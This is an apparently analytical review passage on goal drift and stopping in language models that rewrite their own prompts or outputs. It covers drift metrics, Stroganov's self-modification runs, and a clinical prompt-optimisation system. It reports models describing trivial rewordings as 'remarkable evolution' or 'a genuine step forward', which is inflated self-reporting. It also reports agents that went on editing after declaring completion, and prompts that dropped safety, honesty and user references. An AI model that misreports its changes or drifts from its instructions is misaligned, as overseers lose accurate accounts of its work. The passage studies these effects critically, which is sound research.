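Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose to measure drift directly. They had a language model with 8 billion parameters revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. After each cycle, they compared the current answer with the first one, which therefore served as the anchor. Their goal drift index is a weighted sum of four differences:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{words}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}.$$

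The first term uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are unrelated. The second compares how often each word occurs, and the third compares features such as length and the use of lists. The last compares the embeddings of recent answers, as a group, with those of the answers at the start. The researchers chose the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 to match human labels of drift on a small set of trial runs.

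Quality scores rose by 18.3 per cent in programming, 16.8 per cent in mathematics and 3.8 per cent in truthfulness. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.35, below the threshold. But Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same process without their safeguards, so the result does not show that the index prevented drift.

Despite its name, the index measures changes in the text of answers, which may have little to do with goals. It rises when a correct program replaces a wrong one of a different length. An answer with an unrelated meaning adds only 0.19 through the first term. If the other three differences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, the total is 0.38, which is too low to trigger an alarm. Sahoo and colleagues also note that the index cannot reveal a problem already present in the first answers.

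Their figures for settling contradict each other. In one place they report that 27.5 per cent of tasks converged, and in another that 173 of 189 did (91.5 per cent). They counted 170 occasions when quality fell after improving, 117 of them in a single task, where the model seemed to alternate between solution strategies. Since no task ran for more than 20 cycles, the 117 must include several drops per cycle. If the alternation is real, it is an example of cycling that an average over 189 tasks would hide.

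## Language models that rewrite their own instructions

A language model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, is a part the model can rewrite without training. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models the tools to do this and let each one decide when it was finished. Each model wrote its own new prompts, tested them and judged the results, with no benchmark or outside judge.

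Every run began with an empty prompt. In each round, the model read its current prompt and a handover note from the previous round, drafted a replacement, and held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft. It then committed the draft as the next version, tried another draft, or declared that it was finished.

Stroganov ran each model three times under each of three instructions, for a total of 54 runs. The first instruction set no goal, the second was for the model to make itself happier, and the third was for it to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. In every run, Stroganov told the model that stopping was acceptable, and runs normally ended at version 20.

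### Which models stopped

The models declared themselves finished in 31 of the 54 runs.

| Model | No goal | "Happier" | "Better" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
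| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |
| All | 83% | 50% | 39% | 57% |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the goal. This is clearly true of the Claude models, which always stopped, usually within three versions. But the goal seems to matter a lot for the other four models. Together they stopped in 9 of 12 runs with no goal, 3 of 12 when asked to become happier, and 1 of 12 when asked to become better. Each model had three runs per condition, so one different outcome would change its stopping rate in that condition by 33 percentage points, and only the large contrasts mean much. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

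The limit of 20 versions makes "did not stop" hard to interpret. Nineteen of the 23 unfinished runs ended only because they reached that limit. One Grok-4 run stopped on its own at version 20, so some of the others might have stopped soon after the limit. The three Grok-4 runs with the goal of becoming better ended at version 18 or 19 because they reached the context length limit. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to version 101 to see whether it would stop, and it didn't.

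### Ways of carrying on

GPT-4o kept rewording the prompt. In its longest run, the prompt mostly stayed between 200 and 300 words, but about 30 per cent of the distinct words were new in a typical round. Version 50 had the same eight sections as version 49, but GPT-4o had changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering", which it described as a "remarkable evolution".

When asked to become better, Grok-4 added values to a list. One of its prompts grew from 78 to 212 words. In another run, a late change added only the words "health literacy", and Grok-4 described the change as "a genuine step forward".

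When asked to become happier, GPT-5.1 added permissions to its prompts, such as "It is okay to plainly like how you work." The prompts grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800, and the model never judged the list of permissions complete.

Gemini-3 Pro invented new personas. In one run it called itself the Weaver at versions 10, 14 and 19, and each time the next version was the Gardener. As the Gardener at version 15, it explained that the Weaver's tapestry was dead because it could not grow. This is the closest thing to a cycle in the study, but only the personas recurred. Their order varied, and most of the vocabulary changed from one version to the next. When asked to become better, Gemini-3 Pro also kept changing persona, but the personas progressed, from a "Strategic Thought Partner" at version 5 to an "Insight Engine" at version 20.

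Claude Sonnet 4.5 once did the opposite, cutting a 269-word prompt to eight words over six versions: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." In its own tests, it found no loss of ability compared with the previous 50-word version, and it stopped there.

### Rejecting one's own drafts

The two models that always stopped also rejected the most drafts and tested each version most heavily.

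| Model | Drafts written | Drafts rejected | Test conversations per round | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88 | 72% | 14.1 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85 | 68% | 18.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 283 | 44% | 5.3 | 2 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 138 | 18% | 5.0 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 146 | 16% | 2.7 | 4 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 252 | 4% | 2.8 | 1 of 9 |

This is a correlation across six models, and most of it comes from the contrast between the Claude models and GPT-4o. Gemini-3 Pro rejected more than twice the share of drafts that Grok-4 did but stopped in a third as many runs. Stopping may also create part of the correlation, because a model that stops leaves its last drafts uncommitted, and in a short run those are a large share of the total.

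More careful testing didn't reliably lead to stopping either. When asked to become better, Grok-4 reused earlier test questions 37 times to check that it had not become worse, far more often than any other model, but it never stopped.

### The old prompt judges the new one

Stroganov also checked whether the committed changes were improvements. For each of a sample of changes made by models trying to become better, he took a question the model had used in its own tests and generated one answer under the old prompt and one under the new. The model, under the old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the pair counted as indistinguishable if the verdicts disagreed. He left out Gemini-3 Pro because it was no longer available.

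| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Stroganov takes GPT-4o's result to mean that its answers stayed the same while its prompt changed. But the result may be due as much to how GPT-4o judges answers. A judge guessing at random would agree with itself about half the time, so it would have about a one-in-a-million chance of disagreeing with itself 20 times out of 20. GPT-4o must have been choosing by position, and a strong enough position bias would also hide real differences between answers. A second judge, the same model with no prompt, gave similar results but could share the bias.

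GPT-5.1's changes look harmful, since the judge favoured the old prompt in 8 of the 11 clear verdicts and often preferred its shorter, more concrete answers. But if each verdict were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would still occur 23 per cent of the time.

The Claude models' good results come mostly from their first change, when the old prompt was empty. On later changes, the two models together had only six comparisons, in which the new prompt was better twice, worse twice and indistinguishable twice. The check therefore cannot show whether these models stopped at the right time. Even a first prompt did not reliably improve on a model's default behaviour. Across all five models, it won 9 of 16 comparisons and lost 5.

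GPT-4o committed changes that it could not tell apart from no change, so the guarantee that a finite system with a shared score must stop does not apply to it. In 631 notes explaining their decisions, the models never considered that a test result might be due to chance, and none repeated a test to find out.

### What the prompts kept and what they lost

Stroganov used a language model to identify the values in the first and last prompts of every run. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of the nine runs for every model, and were already present in the first version. Helpfulness appeared in only four of GPT-4o's runs. No model adopted deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power as a value.

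The vocabulary was less stable. In 22 of the 54 runs, a keyword search showed that the prompt had lost at least one of four groups of terms, for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. The Claude models lost terms as they shortened their prompts, while GPT-4o and Gemini-3 Pro kept adding and removing them. A prompt may still express a value after losing the words for it. For example, "Thinking together" may stand for helpfulness.

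The models' descriptions of themselves could change more. When asked to become happier, GPT-4o at first wrote about itself as an AI, but it had stopped doing so by version 10. One of its final prompts begins "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy". Mentions of the user also tended to disappear when the goal was to become happier. On average, 31 per cent of a run's prompts mentioned the user, compared with 99 per cent when the goal was to become better.

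The prompts began empty, so they contained no original objective from which to measure drift. Stroganov instead asked each unmodified model about its values and compared the answers with that model's final prompts. For all five models he could test, the final prompts were closer to the model's own original answers than to those of other models, although the margins were small, between 0.03 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' weights never changed, which may have pulled each new prompt towards the same values. A system that also retrained its weights would not have this protection against drift.

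An agent can behave differently even when the wording of its instructions is the same. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's self-description from careful to decisive and let it store memories under the new description. Its answers to five test tasks rose from 2.0 to 7.0 on a scale of decisiveness. When Tallam restored the old description but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4, so about two thirds of the shift remained. Anyone who had read only the self-description would have concluded that the agent was back to normal. The test was small and used one older model, GPT-4.1-mini.

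### Does stopping mean settling?

Stroganov's runs ended as soon as a model declared itself finished, so they do not show whether it had reached a fixed point or would have made further changes if asked again. The closest tests on newer models concern code and prose, and they suggest that some models might have kept making changes.

Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, gave coding agents 60 programs that were already clean and asked them ten times in a row to tidy the code further. They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the measured improvement came in the first turn. The agents left the code unchanged in 454 of 3,000 turns, but every model later started editing again. Agents resumed even after declaring the task complete, a declaration that Stroganov's method would have counted as finishing. The agents may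 have kept editing only because the user kept asking, in which case whether they stopped depended on the request as well as the code.

Agents can also keep working without changing the result. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coding agent built on Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. In one of the paper's two set-ups, the agent then submitted the solution it already had in 80 to 87 per cent of these runs.

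Another approach ignores declarations and measures how much the text changes. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of scientific papers ten times each while preserving their meaning. Every abstract reached a point where two revisions in a row changed less than 2 per cent of the text. At the default setting, which includes some randomness, 47 abstracts came back unchanged at least once. Only 28 were unchanged in the last round, so the other 19 had stopped changing and then changed again. At minimum randomness, all 50 came back unchanged at least once, and 46 were unchanged in the last round.

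This measure can miss gradual drift. In two of Grok-4's three attempts to become better, consecutive prompts soon shared at least 95 per cent of their vocabulary, so by this standard they had almost settled. But small additions in the same direction add up, and one of the prompts nearly tripled in length. Comparing each version with an early one, as well as with the previous one, would reveal this growth.

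An agent's description of itself may also stay the same because the agent had little opportunity to change it. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) placed 25 agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a simulated world. Each agent could revise a description of its own identity, but only after accumulating enough important memories, and the original description stayed fixed and visible. As the researchers raised the memory threshold, the number of agents that revised their description within 40 steps fell from five to two to one, though each threshold was run only once.

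### Swings despite an outside score

Instability can also occur when the score comes from outside the model. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, studied a system at Massachusetts General Hospital that rewrites its own prompt for finding symptoms in patients' notes. It used an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, and 400 notes that clinicians had labelled, half for development and half for validation.

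The system has targets for both sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, and specificity, the share of other notes it correctly clears. In each iteration, it works on a measure that is still below target. Rewriting the prompt to exclude false alarms made it miss real cases, and rewriting it to catch those cases brought the false alarms back. Similarly, the person in the seven-sentence example went in circles because someone kept changing which part of the score mattered most.

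The swings were worst for brain fog, a symptom of long COVID that appeared in only about six of the 200 validation notes. Sensitivity moved between 0 and 1, and in the third and sixth iterations the system found no cases. Its accuracy was still at least 95 per cent, because almost every note was negative. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is more informative here because it is high only if the system finds most true cases and most of the notes it flags are true cases.

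| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, first iteration | F1, seventh iteration | Best F1 in any iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 (second) |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 (first) |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 (sixth) |

Cagan and colleagues report that rarer symptoms led to more severe instability. That fits the swings in sensitivity but not the final scores, since the score for shortness of breath, the most common symptom, fell far more than the score for chest pain.

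The system already had a safeguard that returned to the previous prompt and tried again if a new one scored lower on the development notes, but this did not prevent the decline on the validation notes. The researchers then added an agent that redirected the search whenever progress stalled. For brain fog, this raised the best F1 on the development notes to 0.47, but the F1 on the validation notes was zero. The new agent reduced the swings on the development notes by fitting the prompt to them more closely.

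Running all seven iterations and then choosing the one with the best development score worked better. This avoided the collapse, but the first iteration had the best score for all three symptoms, so the six later rewrites contributed nothing. The second iteration would have been much better for brain fog, but the development notes contained too few cases to show it.
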